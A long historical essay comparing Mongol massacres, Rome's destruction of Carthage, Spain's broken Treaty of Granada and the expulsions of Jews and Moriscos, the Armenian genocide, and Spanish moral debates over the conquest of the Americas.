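When the Mongols took Baghdad in 1258, they massacred and protected people in the same operation. The city was the seat of the caliph, the highest religious authority in Sunni Islam. Hülegü, a grandson of Chinggis Khan, attacked it after the caliph had defied him and Hülegü's envoys had been assaulted as they left the city. When soldiers and townspeople came out hoping for mercy, the Mongols sorted them into groups and killed them. The caliph surrendered on 10 February, and Hülegü made him order everyone else to disarm and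 come out, then killed those who obeyed. A general massacre and pillage followed until 16 February. Christians, Muslim scholars and certain merchants survived, some of them because they had marked their houses on Mongol instructions. On 20 February, the day the caliph died, a new official began restoring the main mosque. The city's most famous college reopened the following year.

### How many died?

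The medieval figures are enormous, and Jackson believes few of those for the great cities.

| City | Medieval figures for the dead | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Merv, 1221 | 700,000; over 1,300,000 | The chronicler with the higher figure adds that the Mongols soon returned and killed another 10,000 |
| Nishapur, 1221 | 1,747,000 | The city could have supported only a fraction of this number |
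| Herat, 1222 | 550,000; over 1,600,000; 2,400,000 | The highest figure is a report of 600,000 for one quarter of the city, multiplied by four |
| Baghdad, 1258 | "Several tens of thousands" in the eastern city; 800,000; 1,800,000; 2,000,000 | The highest figure comes from Hülegü, who wanted to overawe the king of France into an alliance |

Refugees had crowded into some of these cities, so the dead could outnumber the normal population, but not by this much. The Mongols counted corpses, often by cutting an ear from each, but they also exaggerated the totals to frighten other rulers. Jackson finds the figures for smaller towns, such as 40,000 dead at Qazvin and 70,000 at Nasa, easier to believe. He agrees with Morgan that the big numbers show only that the killing was unprecedented in scale.

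Nobody knows how much of Iran's population died. The best indirect evidence is tax revenue, which the fourteenth-century historian Mustawfī compared with earlier levels. In the region around Hamadan it had fallen by almost 99 per cent, from 25,200,000 dinars to 350,000, and in Anatolia from over 15,000,000 to 3,300,000. The population around Hamadan can't have fallen nearly that much, and bad government after the conquest presumably explains part of the loss. But revenue fell much less in Kirman, a south-eastern province that submitted early and was never invaded, and Jackson takes this as a sign that the conquest did much of the damage. Recovery was uneven. Bukhara and Samarkand were prosperous again within a generation, while a census of Herat in 1240 found only 6,900 people.

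The evidence for China is better but still ambiguous. Shippensburg University's *China under the Mongols* gives China a population of about 120 million in 1200, counting the northern and southern states together, and 70 million in 1290. Popular estimates that the Mongols killed 40 million or more people depend heavily on this gap. The drop was steepest in the north, where the Jin dynasty counted more than seven million households in 1207 and the Mongols counted fewer than two million in the 1230s. But the people missing from the later count had not necessarily died. Wikipedia's *Destruction under the Mongol Empire* cites the demographer John Durand, who thought the Mongol censuses were very incomplete, and the historian Diana Lary, who describes northerners fleeing south in massive numbers.

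Many others died of causes that are hard to separate from the war. *Was There a "Thirteenth-and-Fourteenth-Century Turning-Point"?* lists civil war, famine, epidemics and a colder climate alongside the conquest. The China Project's *A Mongol siege, the Black Death, and the end of two dynasties* reports Robert Hymes's theory that plague was already killing people in north China around the time of the siege of Kaifeng, the Jin capital, which ended in 1233. If Hymes is right, the armies may have spread a disease that killed more people than the soldiers did. Millions of northern Chinese surely died because of the invasion, but no source allows a more exact figure.

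### Carthage, 146 BCE

Rome used destruction as a warning to others long before the Mongols did. Carthage, a trading city in what is now Tunisia, had lost two wars to Rome when a third began in 149 BCE. It surrendered almost at once and gave up its weapons. The Romans then ordered the inhabitants to abandon the city, which the Senate had already decided to destroy. They refused, and held out until 146. Berger, in *The Long History of Violent Extremism*, cites an estimate of at least 150,000 deaths when the city fell. Dickinson College Commentaries adds that 50,000 survivors surrendered and went into slavery, and that the story of Romans salting the earth is a modern fable.

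Carthage had less chance to save itself than most cities the Mongols attacked. Kosmos Society's *The Punic Wars Part III* quotes the historian Adrian Goldsworthy, who concludes that Rome deliberately provoked the war and exploited each Carthaginian concession. The Mongols also sometimes broke their word after a surrender, but usually to punish a stubborn defence.

In *The First Genocide*, Ben Kiernan (2004) considers Rome's destruction of Carthage a genocide and compares the ideas of Cato, the senator who campaigned for it, with those behind twentieth-century genocides. Taylor (2023), in *A Tale of Three Cities*, groups Carthage with Corinth, which Rome also destroyed in 146 BC, and Numantia in Spain, which it destroyed in 133 BC. In each case Rome ignored who had been disloyal, enslaved the survivors and kept them from coming back. Taylor calls this "conspicuous destruction", meant to deter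 others, and argues that it warrants consideration as genocide because Rome set out to destroy each civic community as such.

Whether Rome committed genocide against Carthage depends on which group one has in mind. Rome ended the Carthaginians as a body of citizens, but it spared seven other towns in the region, and the Punic language outlived the city. Smithsonian Magazine quotes the historian Eve MacDonald, who writes of a "Punic diaspora" and reports a belief that Africa was never so Punic as after Carthage fell. This survival doesn't rule out genocide, which can be partial. Rome's original demand that the Carthaginians move inland is a bigger problem for the charge, because those who obeyed would have stayed alive. The historian Serge Lancel, whom Kiernan cites, considered the order a death sentence because the Carthaginians would have lost their temples and cemeteries, but the Genocide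 Convention doesn't cover cultural destruction. The case for genocide is therefore much stronger for the siege and its aftermath than for the ultimatum, and stronger for the citizens of Carthage than for Punic speakers in general.

### Did terror work?

Massacre probably made later conquests easier. When Hülegü arrived in Iran in the 1250s, hardly anyone except the Ismailis fought him, and Jackson thinks it reasonable to assume that thirty years of Mongol campaigns had discouraged resistance. In 1260 Aleppo held out for a week and suffered a massacre, after which Damascus, Hama and Homs surrendered. But these three cities might have surrendered anyway, since they faced a very large army and had little prospect of rescue.

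Terror was much less effective when the Mongols looked beatable. Merv and Nishapur were already in ruins when news spread that a Khwarazmian prince had defeated a Mongol army at Parwan, in what is now Afghanistan. Several towns that had submitted then revolted, including Herat and Balkh, which the Mongols destroyed. In 1260 the rulers of Egypt, who had taken in many refugees from the Mongols, killed Hülegü's envoys and defeated the army he had left in Syria. Similarly, Numantia in Spain was still fighting Rome years after the Romans destroyed Carthage and Corinth.

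Such a threat also fails if people think they will die whether or not they surrender. Hülegü killed several rulers he had promised to spare, and his dynasty's own historian admitted that this made others fight on. The people of Harim, in Syria, offered to surrender if a Muslim officer they trusted would guarantee their lives. The officer gave his oath, but Hülegü was so insulted that he had them all killed, including the infants.

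### How the two groups fared

The people of Kirman and Fars, in southern Iran, submitted early, and most of them kept their lives and land. They also kept their language, mosques and Islamic courts, although Muslims lost their legal superiority, and some of the income from their charitable endowments went to Christians and Jews. Their dynasties kept ruling as tributaries, so at least the elite had more say than Orthodox Christians had under the Ottomans. Towns that submitted in the path of an army did worse, because they had to send their sons to the next siege.

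The Mongols killed most people in Merv and Nishapur, and the surviving craftsmen lost their homes. The Mongols took some of them to Central Asia, where the craftsmen had no say in anything. Religion is the only test on which resistance made little lasting difference. Survivors in Baghdad could worship on much the same terms as Muslims in Kirman, and the Mongols paid for some of the rebuilding elsewhere. Ögedei sent two groups of silk weavers back to Herat, and Möngke's mother, a Christian, gave 1,000 silver ingots for a Muslim college in Bukhara. The Ismailis did not recover in this way, because the Mongols had set out to destroy their faith as well as their fortresses.

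## Why did rulers withdraw toleration they had promised?

Towns that submitted to the Mongols had only a commander's word for their safety, but the Muslims of Granada, the last Muslim-ruled state in Spain, got a written treaty. In November 1491 King Ferdinand of Aragon and Queen Isabella of Castile guaranteed them their mosques, judges and property for ever. By 1502 Islam was illegal throughout Castile, and by 1614 Spain had expelled nearly all the descendants of its Muslims. In 1856 the Ottoman sultan promised his Christian subjects equality, but in 1915 the empire's government began to exterminate the Armenians.

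### Muslims and Jews under medieval Christian kings

As the Christian kings of Spain and Portugal conquered their way south, they let many Muslims stay and worship, mostly because they needed the labour. Soyer (2007), in *The Persecution of the Jews and Muslims of Portugal*, writes that the thirteenth-century conquerors of Valencia had too few Christian settlers to expel Muslims as punishment, even after revolts. Around 1500, about 100,000 of Valencia's 300,000 people were still Muslims, according to Ardit (2009), in *The expulsion of the Moriscos from the Catalan Countries*. When the Muslims of Andalusia and Murcia rebelled in the 1260s, the king of Castile expelled rebels from Andalusia but left the Muslims of Toledo alone. In Murcia, the rebels kept their property, customs and laws.

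This kind of toleration lasted as long as the king found it useful. In 1224 the emperor Frederick II deported Muslim rebels from Sicily to Lucera, a town in southern Italy, and later recruited his bodyguard from them. In 1300 a king from another dynasty disbanded the colony and enslaved its people.

Jews depended even more directly on the king, who regarded them as his property. In 1391 mobs killed thousands of Jews in Castile and Aragon, and many of the survivors accepted baptism. These converts and their descendants, the *conversos*, could hold offices that Jews could not, and many Christians suspected them of practising Judaism in secret. In 1478 Ferdinand and Isabella got the pope's permission to set up an Inquisition to investigate the *conversos*.

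### The Treaty of Granada

The treaty, which Milestone Documents' *Surrender Treaty of the Kingdom of Granada* reproduces at length, was more generous than the terms the Ottomans gave Christians. Muslims kept their mosques and the income from religious endowments. Their own judges would hear their disputes under Islamic law, and a Christian and a Muslim would jointly judge cases between the two groups. They would pay no more tribute than they had paid their own kings, and would never have to wear a badge as Jews did. The king and queen promised that nobody would force a Muslim to become a Christian, and extended this protection to Christian women who had converted to Islam and married Muslims. Anyone who wanted to leave could sell their property and sail to North Africa, at first on ships provided by the crown.

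Granada had no way to enforce the terms of its surrender. Before the handover, 500 relatives of leading citizens went to the Spanish as hostages for ten days, and the Spanish gave none in return. If a royal official broke the terms, only Ferdinand and Isabella could punish him. In November 1491 they had good reason to offer generous terms, because a siege is expensive and the city still had its walls and artillery. Once they held both, they risked little more than a riot by breaking a clause. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The stronger side may sincerely offer good terms to end a fight, but the weaker side can't rely on them, because surrendering removes the reason for the offer.

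A foreign protector might have helped, but Granada had none. Its king, Boabdil, had appealed to the Muslim rulers of Fez and Egypt, but according to Foreign Exchanges' *Today in European history*, the most he got was a stern letter from the Egyptian sultan to Ferdinand, which had no effect. The right to leave was more useful, since a family that had reached Morocco no longer needed Ferdinand to keep his word. But Boabdil and much of the elite soon left, so those who stayed had fewer leaders.

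### The Jews of Spain and Portugal

The treaty gave Granada's Jews three years, from December 1491, to convert or leave. On 31 March 1492 Ferdinand and Isabella ordered every Jew in their kingdoms to leave by the end of July. On a plain reading, this order broke a clause of the treaty within three months of their entering the city.

In the edict, reproduced in full in COJS's *Edict of the Expulsion of the Jews from Spain, 1492*, Ferdinand and Isabella complained that Jews were drawing converts back to Judaism by teaching them prayers, telling them the dates of fasts and bringing them unleavened bread. They had already tried to stop this with separate Jewish quarters, the Inquisition and a partial expulsion from Andalusia. They also defended collective punishment, arguing that if members of a corporation commit a grave crime, it is reasonable to dissolve the corporation and punish the lesser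 members along with the greater. Jews could sell their property but could not take gold, silver or coins abroad, so many had to sell for very little.

Estimates of how many Jews left Spain differ widely. A Hebrew account from 1495, which Fordham University publishes in translation, gives 50,000 or 53,000 families, perhaps a quarter of a million people. Jewish Virtual Library's *Modern Jewish History* gives about 200,000. But Starr-LeBeau, in *Jews, Expulsion of (Spain; Portugal)*, reports Henry Kamen's estimate that Castile and Aragon had no more than 80,000 Jews. On that basis, at most 40,000 to 50,000 people left, and many of them had come back as Christians by 1499. The lower figures are more credible because they are based on the size of the Jewish communities.

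Most of the exiles went to Portugal. King Manuel wanted to marry Ferdinand and Isabella's daughter, and they insisted that he expel Portugal's Jews first. In December 1496 he ordered them to leave within eleven months, but then closed every port except Lisbon. During 1497 he had tens of thousands baptized by force. According to Hessayon (2009), reviewing Soyer's book, Portugal had at most 30,000 Jews. Manuel evidently wanted to keep them as taxpayers and traders, and he promised not to investigate their beliefs for twenty years.

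Manuel's order also expelled Portugal's Muslims, although they had not rebelled. He let them sell their houses and leave, whereas he forced the Jews to be baptized. Damião de Góis, a sixteenth-century Portuguese chronicler, wrote that Manuel treated them differently because Muslim rulers could take revenge on the Christians in their own lands, while the Jews had no state to avenge them. Góis was writing decades later and may have been guessing at the motive.

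Over time, many Spanish and Portuguese Jews reached the Ottoman Empire, where Sultan Bayezid II admitted them on the usual terms for non-Muslims. Many settled in Salonica (now Thessaloniki, in Greece), where Jews made up more than half the registered households by 1519. Many of their descendants still spoke a form of Spanish four centuries later. The sultan gained taxpayers, weavers and merchants. The popular story that he mocked Ferdinand for impoverishing Spain and enriching the Ottomans comes from later Jewish writers and may be invented.

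### From forced baptism to expulsion

The treaty with Granada's Muslims held for about eight years. In 1499 Francisco Jiménez de Cisneros, the archbishop of Toledo, came to the city and began pressuring Christians who had converted to Islam, and their children, although the treaty protected such families. The Muslim quarter rioted, and revolts followed in the nearby Alpujarra mountains. Ferdinand and Isabella held that the rebels had forfeited the treaty, and required them to be baptized to receive a pardon. In 1502 they told the Muslims in the rest of Castile, who had not rebelled, to convert or leave. Soyer's article *Manuel I of Portugal and the End of the Toleration of Islam* shows that Manuel had also urged Ferdinand and Isabella to stop tolerating Islam while he was negotiating another Spanish marriage in 1501.

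Navarre, by then under Ferdinand's control, followed in 1516. In Valencia, Christian rebels who hated the nobility forcibly baptized many of the nobles' Muslim tenants in the early 1520s. A board of theologians ruled in 1525 that these baptisms were valid, which made the victims legally Christian. By 1526 the crown had extended conversion to all its remaining Muslims. Exile was still officially allowed, but only by very long routes. Muslims from Castile had to leave through the Basque country, and those from Aragon and Valencia through Galicia, in the far north-west. Bernard Vincent, in García-Arenal and Wiegers (2014), *The Expulsion of the Moriscos from Spain*, infers that the kings did not want a mass departure.

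The baptized Muslims and their descendants became known as Moriscos. Many went on practising Islam in private, and officials tended to see signs of it everywhere. History Today's *Spain's Ethnic Cleansing of the Muslim Moriscos* describes how Christians took Arabic speech, diet, dances and songs as proof of continued loyalty to Islam. In 1567 King Philip II banned the Arabic language and traditional dress in Granada. The Moriscos there rebelled at Christmas 1568, with some help from Algiers and Ottoman volunteers, and the war lasted until early 1571. The crown moved 80,000 to 90,000 of them to other parts of Castile. Philip's council first agreed to expel the Moriscos from Spain in 1582, but the crown did not act on the decision for 27 years.

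Philip III finally decided to expel the Moriscos in April 1609. Troops and ships removed them from Valencia first, because it had the most Moriscos and was closest to Algeria, and then from the other regions one by one. Tribes near Oran attacked some of the first exiles to land, and when the news got back, two revolts broke out in Valencia. Families from Andalusia could keep children under seven only if they went to a Christian country, so thousands sailed to Marseille and tried to reach North Africa from there. Pedro Aznar Cardona, who approved of the expulsion, watched Moriscos walking to the frontier in summer heat and paying for water and shade, and wrote that many died.

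The totals are more certain than those for 1492. The historian Henri Lapeyre, working from government documents, counted between 243,000 and 248,000 people expelled by September 1610, and Vincent allows for at most 29,000 more by 1614. *The Morisco Diaspora and the Morisco Networks across the Mediterranean* (2025) puts the total at about 300,000. The captions on paintings the king commissioned add up to 155,198 people from Valencia alone, about a third more than Lapeyre's 116,022. Vincent thinks that 10 to 15 per cent of the Moriscos stayed or came back.

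Valencia lost almost a third of its people, but economic historians disagree about how much harm this did. Chaney and Hornbeck (2016), in *Economic dynamics in the Malthusian era*, found that total output fell in former Morisco districts while output per person rose, as Thomas Malthus's model predicts when fewer people share the same land. Higher incomes should then have led to more births and immigration until output per person fell back to the level elsewhere, but in some places this took until 1786. Chaney and Hornbeck suggest that landlords' heavy demands may have slowed resettlement.

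Other studies also find that some people gained. *The Barony of Castellnovo faced with the Expulsion of the Moriscos* (Salas, 2024) shows that one Valencian estate became more profitable for its lords after the expulsion. Ardit thinks the expulsion probably sped up the growth of a capitalist economy in Valencia. But *Une perspective malthusienne du repeuplement après l'expulsion des Morisques d'Espagne* (Marco-Gracia and Guerrouche, 2020) compared five resettled villages with three that had never had Moriscos, and found that the resettled ones grew faster but were poorer. So the expulsion may have cost the crown and the landowners less than the cost explanation of toleration would suggest, though none of these findings measures what the Moriscos lost.

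### Which explanation fits?

Ferdinand and Isabella could break the treaty because Granada's Muslims had no means to enforce it, but that doesn't explain why they wanted to. Valencia's Muslims had been just as helpless since the thirteenth century, yet they worshipped openly until the 1520s. Their allies were powerful landlords, who would lose rent if the Muslims left. Granada's Muslims had few such allies.

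Fear of foreign enemies was reasonable in 1570, when the Ottomans were at war with Spain and Moriscos were helping North African pirates. It explains the expulsion of 1609 less well, because by then the Ottomans were busy with Iran and with rebellions in Anatolia. Ardit concludes that the motive was basically religious. García-Arenal and Wiegers give more weight to Morocco, whose new sultan the Spanish suspected of plotting with the Moriscos. Both accounts are compatible with the timing. Spain had just signed a truce with the Dutch, and its galleys were free because the Ottoman fleet was elsewhere, so the government could carry out an expulsion that it had considered too risky for decades. But if security was the only concern, it was odd to send so many angry people to North Africa, where some became pirates and attacked Spanish ships.

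A desire for religious uniformity explains the period from 1492 to 1526 best. The edict against the Jews was meant to protect converts, and the inconvenient exit routes make sense if rulers wanted people to accept baptism rather than leave. But this desire can't explain why rulers expelled sincere Christians. In 1609 some bishops and priests vouched for Moriscos in their parishes, and the Count of Salazar, who ran the expulsion in Castile, made clear he meant to expel them regardless of how they worshipped.

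Those Moriscos were victims of *limpieza de sangre*, or purity of blood, the doctrine that Jewish or Muslim ancestry permanently tainted a Christian. From the fifteenth century, cathedrals, colleges and city councils used it to exclude converts' descendants. The doctrine made full assimilation impossible, because Moriscos who kept their customs looked like secret Muslims and those who gave them up looked like infiltrators. Yet it applied equally to the conversos, and the government discussed expelling them too but never did. They had not rebelled, and no hostile state backed them.

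The legal argument for the expulsion also points to a mixture of motives. Philip's advisers considered charging the Moriscos with heresy, but the Inquisition could only convict individuals after separate trials. The advisers instead charged the whole people with treason, then told the public that the Moriscos were false Christians. Probably no single motive was enough. Descent defined the Moriscos as a group, their supposed link to Muslim powers made them seem dangerous, and peace in Europe gave the king an opportunity to expel them.

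### The Ottoman reversal

The Ottomans had protected Christians as inferiors who paid a special tax. In February 1856, at the end of the Crimean War, Sultan Abdülmecid promised them equality in taxation, schooling, the courts and public office, partly to satisfy Britain and France, his allies against Russia. In 1863 Armenians gained an elected national assembly for their communal affairs. Mylonas, in *The Politics of Nation-Building*, notes that Ottoman officials called the Armenians the "most loyal *millet*" because, unlike the Greeks, Serbs and Bulgarians, they had not rebelled.

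Foreign backing for this promise made the Armenians' position worse. After Russia defeated the empire in 1878, the Treaty of Berlin committed the sultan to protect Armenians in the eastern provinces from Kurdish and Circassian attacks, with the great powers supervising. The powers sent diplomats and protests but no troops. Sultan Abdülhamid II concluded that the Armenians would be the next people to break away with European help, and small Armenian revolutionary parties gave him some evidence for this. From 1894 to 1896, soldiers, Kurdish irregulars and mobs killed an estimated 80,000 to 300,000 Armenians.

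The Young Turks took power in 1908, restored the constitution and at first worked with Armenian parties. Then the Ottoman Empire lost almost all its European territory in the Balkan Wars of 1912–13, and hundreds of thousands of Muslim refugees arrived with stories of massacre. In February 1914 Russia made the government accept foreign inspectors for the Armenian provinces. The empire entered the First World War against Russia that autumn and soon lost an army in the Caucasus. Some Armenians volunteered to fight for Russia, and in April 1915 Armenians in the city of Van took up arms because they feared a massacre.

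That month the government arrested Armenian leaders in Istanbul, and in May it passed a law authorizing deportation. Soldiers killed many of the men near their homes. Guards marched women, children and old people towards the Syrian desert, where many starved and others died in a second wave of massacres in 1916. Muslim families took in tens of thousands of women and children, who generally had to convert to Islam. Officials also deported Armenians from towns in western Anatolia, hundreds of kilometres from the Russian front. These deportations are hard to explain as a measure to secure the army's rear.

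Estimates of the Armenian dead range from about 600,000 to 1.5 million, and many historians put the number at around a million. The private papers of Talat Pasha, the interior minister who directed the deportations, record 1,256,000 Armenians before the war and 284,157 in 1917. Some of those missing from the 1917 figure had fled to Russia or been absorbed into Muslim households. Talat's figures probably left out part of the pre-war population.

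Turkey accepts that many Armenians died but denies that it was genocide. Its official account is that the government relocated a rebellious population in wartime, and that the deaths came from disease, hunger, bandits and fighting between communities. Turkish officials have often put the number of deaths at about 300,000. A few Western historians, such as Guenter Lewy, also doubt that the government planned to destroy the Armenians. The great majority of scholars who study the subject, including Turkish historians such as Taner Akçam, conclude that it did, and the International Association of Genocide Scholars affirmed this in 1997. These scholars still disagree mainly about when the government decided to do so. Vahakn Dadrian thought the plan predated the war, while Ronald Suny argues that the Young Turks became more radical in the panic of early 1915. Suny's view fits better with the Young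 Turks' earlier co-operation with Armenian parties.

### Strength and decline

Spain was at peace when it expelled the Moriscos in 1609, whereas the Ottoman Empire was fighting for survival when it began deporting and killing the Armenians in 1915, so rulers can withdraw toleration whether or not they are in danger. Both governments had come to see a whole people as agents of a foreign enemy after some of its members rebelled or sought help abroad, and both punished people who had done neither. Spain did not expel the conversos, and most Ottoman Jews escaped the fate of the Armenians. Neither group had a hostile state behind it. But religion mattered too, since the Young Turks' forces also massacred Assyrian Christians, who were far fewer than the Armenians.

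The destination made the greatest difference to survival. Spain sent the Moriscos across the sea to countries where Muslims ruled, and had little reason to pursue them there. The Ottomans sent the Armenians to a desert inside the empire, where they remained under the government's control. Foreign support also had opposite effects, depending on how credible it was. If Góis was right, Manuel spared Portugal's Muslims from baptism because other rulers could retaliate. The Armenians' foreign protectors alarmed the Ottoman government without deterring it.

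The four tests give the following results before and after each reversal.

| Test | Granada's Muslims under the treaty | Their descendants by 1614 | Ottoman Armenians around 1870 | Ottoman Armenians by 1918 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | Kept | Mostly kept, with many deaths in the revolt and during removal | Mostly kept, despite raids in the east | Probably more than half dead |
| Land or homes | Kept | Lost after 1570, and again after 1609 | Mostly kept, though Kurdish landlords seized some farms | Lost almost everywhere outside Istanbul and Izmir |
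| Religion, language and law | Kept | Lost in Spain; exiles in North Africa could practise Islam openly | Kept, with their own church and schools | Destroyed in most of Anatolia |
| A say in their future | Slight: their own judges and a promise of consultation | None | Some: an elected communal assembly | None |

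## Did Spain's own moral debate protect the peoples of the Americas?

Spanish clergy first accused their countrymen of wronging the peoples of the Americas under Ferdinand, the king who had broken the Treaty of Granada. For the next sixty years, friars, professors and royal councillors argued about whether the conquest was just, and the Crown changed its laws several times in response. Neither the Ottoman sultans nor the Mongol khans faced critics like these at home, so Spain is a good test of whether moral criticism from within can restrain a dominant power. The critics ended most legal enslavement of Indigenous people and helped to open the courts to them. However, they did not stop the conquests or forced labour, and they came too late to protect the peoples of the Caribbean islands.

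### The encomienda and its first critics

In the early 1500s, governors on Hispaniola, the island now divided between Haiti and the Dominican Republic, began granting settlers *encomiendas*. An encomienda gave a Spaniard, the *encomendero*, the right to tribute and labour from a particular group of Indigenous people, whom the Spanish called Indians. It gave him no title to their land, and he was supposed to protect them and have them taught Christianity. *The Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples of the Americas, 1492-1650* (Newson 1993) describes the labour as largely unregulated at first. Encomenderos needed living workers, unlike settlers elsewhere who wanted empty land, but those who hoped to get rich and go home within a few years had little reason to care how many workers survived after they left.

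In December 1511 the Dominican friar Antonio de Montesinos told the leading settlers of Santo Domingo in a sermon that they were living in mortal sin because of their cruelty to the Indians. "Are these not men?" he asked. The only account of the sermon comes from Bartolomé de las Casas, who wrote it down years later. The settlers demanded a retraction, but Montesinos repeated the charge the next Sunday. King Ferdinand was furious, though he also summoned theologians and lawyers to Burgos to discuss the charge.

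The resulting Laws of Burgos of 1512 kept the encomienda and tried to make it humane. Encomenderos had to feed and house their workers, let them rest for forty days after five months in the mines, and keep pregnant women out of heavy work. They could not beat an Indian or call him a dog. But the laws also required each encomendero to put a third of his Indians in the gold mines, and the inspectors who were to enforce the rules received Indians of their own as a reward.

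In 1513 Ferdinand's lawyers wrote the *Requerimiento* ("requirement"), which commanders had to read out before attacking. It stated that God had put the pope over all mankind and that a pope had given the listeners' lands to the rulers of Spain. If the listeners refused to accept this, the Spanish would make war on them, enslave their wives and children, and hold them responsible for the deaths. The Mongols had also treated refusal as rebellion against Heaven, but the cities they threatened understood the terms. Spanish commanders read the Requerimiento in Spanish, sometimes to empty villages or from the deck of a ship. A notary certified the reading, which helped soldiers sell their captives as lawful slaves. The protest had made the king worry about his legal position, and the document reassured him without helping the Indians.

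In 1537 Pope Paul III issued the bull *Sublimis Deus*, which declared that the Indians were "truly men" and that nobody could take their liberty or property, even if they were not Christians. A companion document threatened slaveholders with excommunication. Charles V, Ferdinand's grandson and successor, objected to this interference in his empire, and the following year Paul withdrew the penalties.

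### What Vitoria rejected, and what he let back in

Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican who held the main chair of theology at Salamanca, lectured on the conquest in January 1539. He planned three parts but gave only the part on Spain's claims to rule, according to the Cambridge edition of *On the American Indians*.

Vitoria began the lecture translated as *The First Relectio* with the question of ownership. Some defenders of the conquest held that Indians could own nothing because they were sinners, unbelievers or, in Aristotle's phrase, slaves by nature. Vitoria replied that neither sin nor unbelief cancels ownership. He said Christian rulers had never taken the property of Muslims living among them on such grounds, though this was too generous to Spain's recent record. He also argued that the Indians were of sound mind, and concluded that they had been true owners, with legitimate rulers,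 before the Spanish arrived.

Vitoria then rejected the usual arguments for Spanish rule. The emperor was not lord of the world, because no law had ever made him so. Even if he were, he would have had jurisdiction over the Indians' provinces but no right to seize them. The pope had no worldly power over unbelievers, so he could not give their lands away, and they did nothing wrong by ignoring him, which left the Requerimiento without a basis. Discovery gave no title to lands that already had owners, and refusing Christianity was no ground for war. Some people claimed that God had delivered the Indians to Spain as he had delivered the Canaanites to the Jews. Vitoria answered that the Babylonians were to blame for attacking Jerusalem even though they fulfilled a prophecy by doing so.

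If he had stopped there, Charles would have had no right to be in Mexico at all. But Vitoria went on to list seven grounds on which Spain could lawfully have gained power:

- Spaniards had a right to travel, trade and collect unowned gold if they did no harm, and could fight if the Indians persistently stopped them.
- They could preach, and could make war on rulers who prevented it.
- They could protect converts whose rulers were forcing them back to their old religion.
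- Once a large part of a people had become Christian, even through threats, the pope could give them a Christian ruler.
- Spaniards could stop human sacrifice, whether or not the people agreed to it.
- A majority could freely choose the king of Spain as their ruler.
- Allies could ask for help in a just war, as the Tlaxcalans had against the Aztecs.

He discussed an eighth ground without endorsing or rejecting it. If the Indians really were incapable of governing themselves, Spain might rule them as a guardian rules children, provided it did so for their good.

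The right to travel and trade had the widest reach. It was mutual on paper, but the Aztecs had no ships that could reach Spain. Vitoria recognized that Indians might reasonably fear armed strangers, and wrote that if they attacked out of fear, the Spanish could defend themselves but not take their cities. He also suspected that the conquerors had gone beyond what was lawful. But he held that a prince fighting a just war is the judge of his enemies, so the Spanish themselves would decide whether these limits applied. He concluded that, with so many Indians now converted, it would be neither expedient nor lawful for the king to give up governing them.

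Vitoria had refuted the official case for the empire and supplied a better one. Charles still disliked the debate, and in November 1539 he told the prior of Vitoria's convent to stop the friars' discussions. Later imperialists viewed Vitoria more favorably. *Defending Empire* quotes warm praise for his courage from Travers Twiss, a British lawyer whom King Leopold II of Belgium paid to defend his occupation of the Congo.

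### The New Laws of 1542

The most persistent critic was Las Casas, who had held an encomienda himself before he gave it up in 1514 and became a Dominican. The reference entry *New Laws of 1542* credits his lobbying with influencing Charles, who issued the code that November. Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *The New Laws of the Indies, 1542* reproduces its main clauses:

- **Slavery.** Nobody could enslave an Indian from then on for any reason, including war or rebellion. Judges had to free existing slaves unless the holder could prove a lawful title, and to pay advocates out of court fines so that the slaves did not have to bring their own cases.
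- **Labour.** Nobody could make Indians work against their will. Taking a free Indian to the pearl fisheries, where many divers died, carried the death penalty.
- **Existing encomiendas.** Officials, bishops, monasteries and hospitals lost theirs at once. Judges had to reduce the largest private ones, and to take Indians away from encomenderos who abused them. In Peru, the leaders of a recent civil war between conquistadors also lost theirs.
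- **Inheritance.** No official could grant a new encomienda. When an encomendero died, his Indians passed to the Crown, and his widow and children could at most get a pension from the tribute.
- **Courts.** Judges had to settle Indians' lawsuits quickly and by their own customs, unless these were "manifestly unjust".

The inheritance clause would have ended the encomienda within a generation. Conscience was only part of the reason for it. Every Indian whom an encomendero lost became a taxpayer of the Crown, and Charles did not want a hereditary nobility to grow up an ocean away. The code also left Africans in slavery, though it required officials to prevent the deaths of those who, like Indians, dived for pearls.

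### Rebellion and repeal

Charles sent Peru its first viceroy, Blasco Núñez Vela, who insisted on enforcing the laws as written. The encomenderos rallied behind Gonzalo Pizarro, a brother of Peru's conqueror. The viceroy's own judges arrested him and put him on a ship, but he escaped and raised an army. Pizarro's men killed him in battle near Quito on 18 January 1546.

In Mexico the royal inspector, Francisco Tello de Sandoval, avoided a revolt by suspending the most hated clauses in 1544 while the settlers appealed to the emperor. The heads of the religious orders in Mexico supported the appeal, so the clergy were divided. The risk of losing the colonies was enough to make Charles repeal the ban on inheritance in October 1545, while the viceroy was still alive.

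Charles then sent a priest, Pedro de la Gasca, to recover Peru. Gasca brought few soldiers but could offer pardons and news of the repeal. When the armies met near Cuzco in April 1548, some 800 of Pizarro's 900 men deserted or surrendered, and Gasca had Pizarro beheaded. He then rewarded loyal settlers with encomiendas. Charles regained control of the Spaniards by giving up much of what he had promised the Indians.

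Good arguments achieved so little partly because the king depended on the encomenderos to hold the country. He had no standing army in Peru, and he would have needed the encomenderos to enforce the inheritance clause that would ruin them. Teaching American History's *De Indis* lists distance from Madrid and poor communications among the reasons, but these mattered less. Despite the distance and furious protests, the judge Alonso López de Cerrato freed several thousand slaves in Guatemala around 1549.

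Encomenderos argued that heritable grants were better for the Indians, since a man would look after people whom his son would inherit. In the 1550s Peruvian encomenderos offered Philip II, Charles's son, millions of ducats to make their grants permanent. Native lords, with Las Casas acting for them, offered to pay more to prevent it, which is some evidence that the Indians disagreed with the encomenderos. Philip accepted neither offer.

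### The debate at Valladolid

In April 1550 Charles ordered a halt to new conquests while a panel of theologians and jurists met at Valladolid to consider how Spain could lawfully carry them out. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a scholar of Aristotle who had never been to the Americas, spoke for about three hours. Las Casas, by then a bishop, read aloud from a manuscript for five days. The two men appeared separately, and no Indigenous person spoke.

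Sepúlveda thought the wars were just. In his view, the Indians were barbarians who would be better off under wiser rulers, and they had committed crimes against nature, such as idolatry and human sacrifice. He also thought conquest would save future victims and make it safe to preach.

Las Casas replied that Aristotle's natural slaves, if they existed, were rare individuals, not whole nations, and that people who built cities and kept laws could obviously govern themselves. He held that Christian rulers had no more right to punish idolatry in Mexico than in any other foreign country. The argument from human sacrifice was harder for him to answer, because he agreed that Christians should rescue the innocent. He argued that a war would kill far more innocent people than it saved, and that those who sacrificed to their gods were making a sincere mistake that preachers could correct by persuasion.

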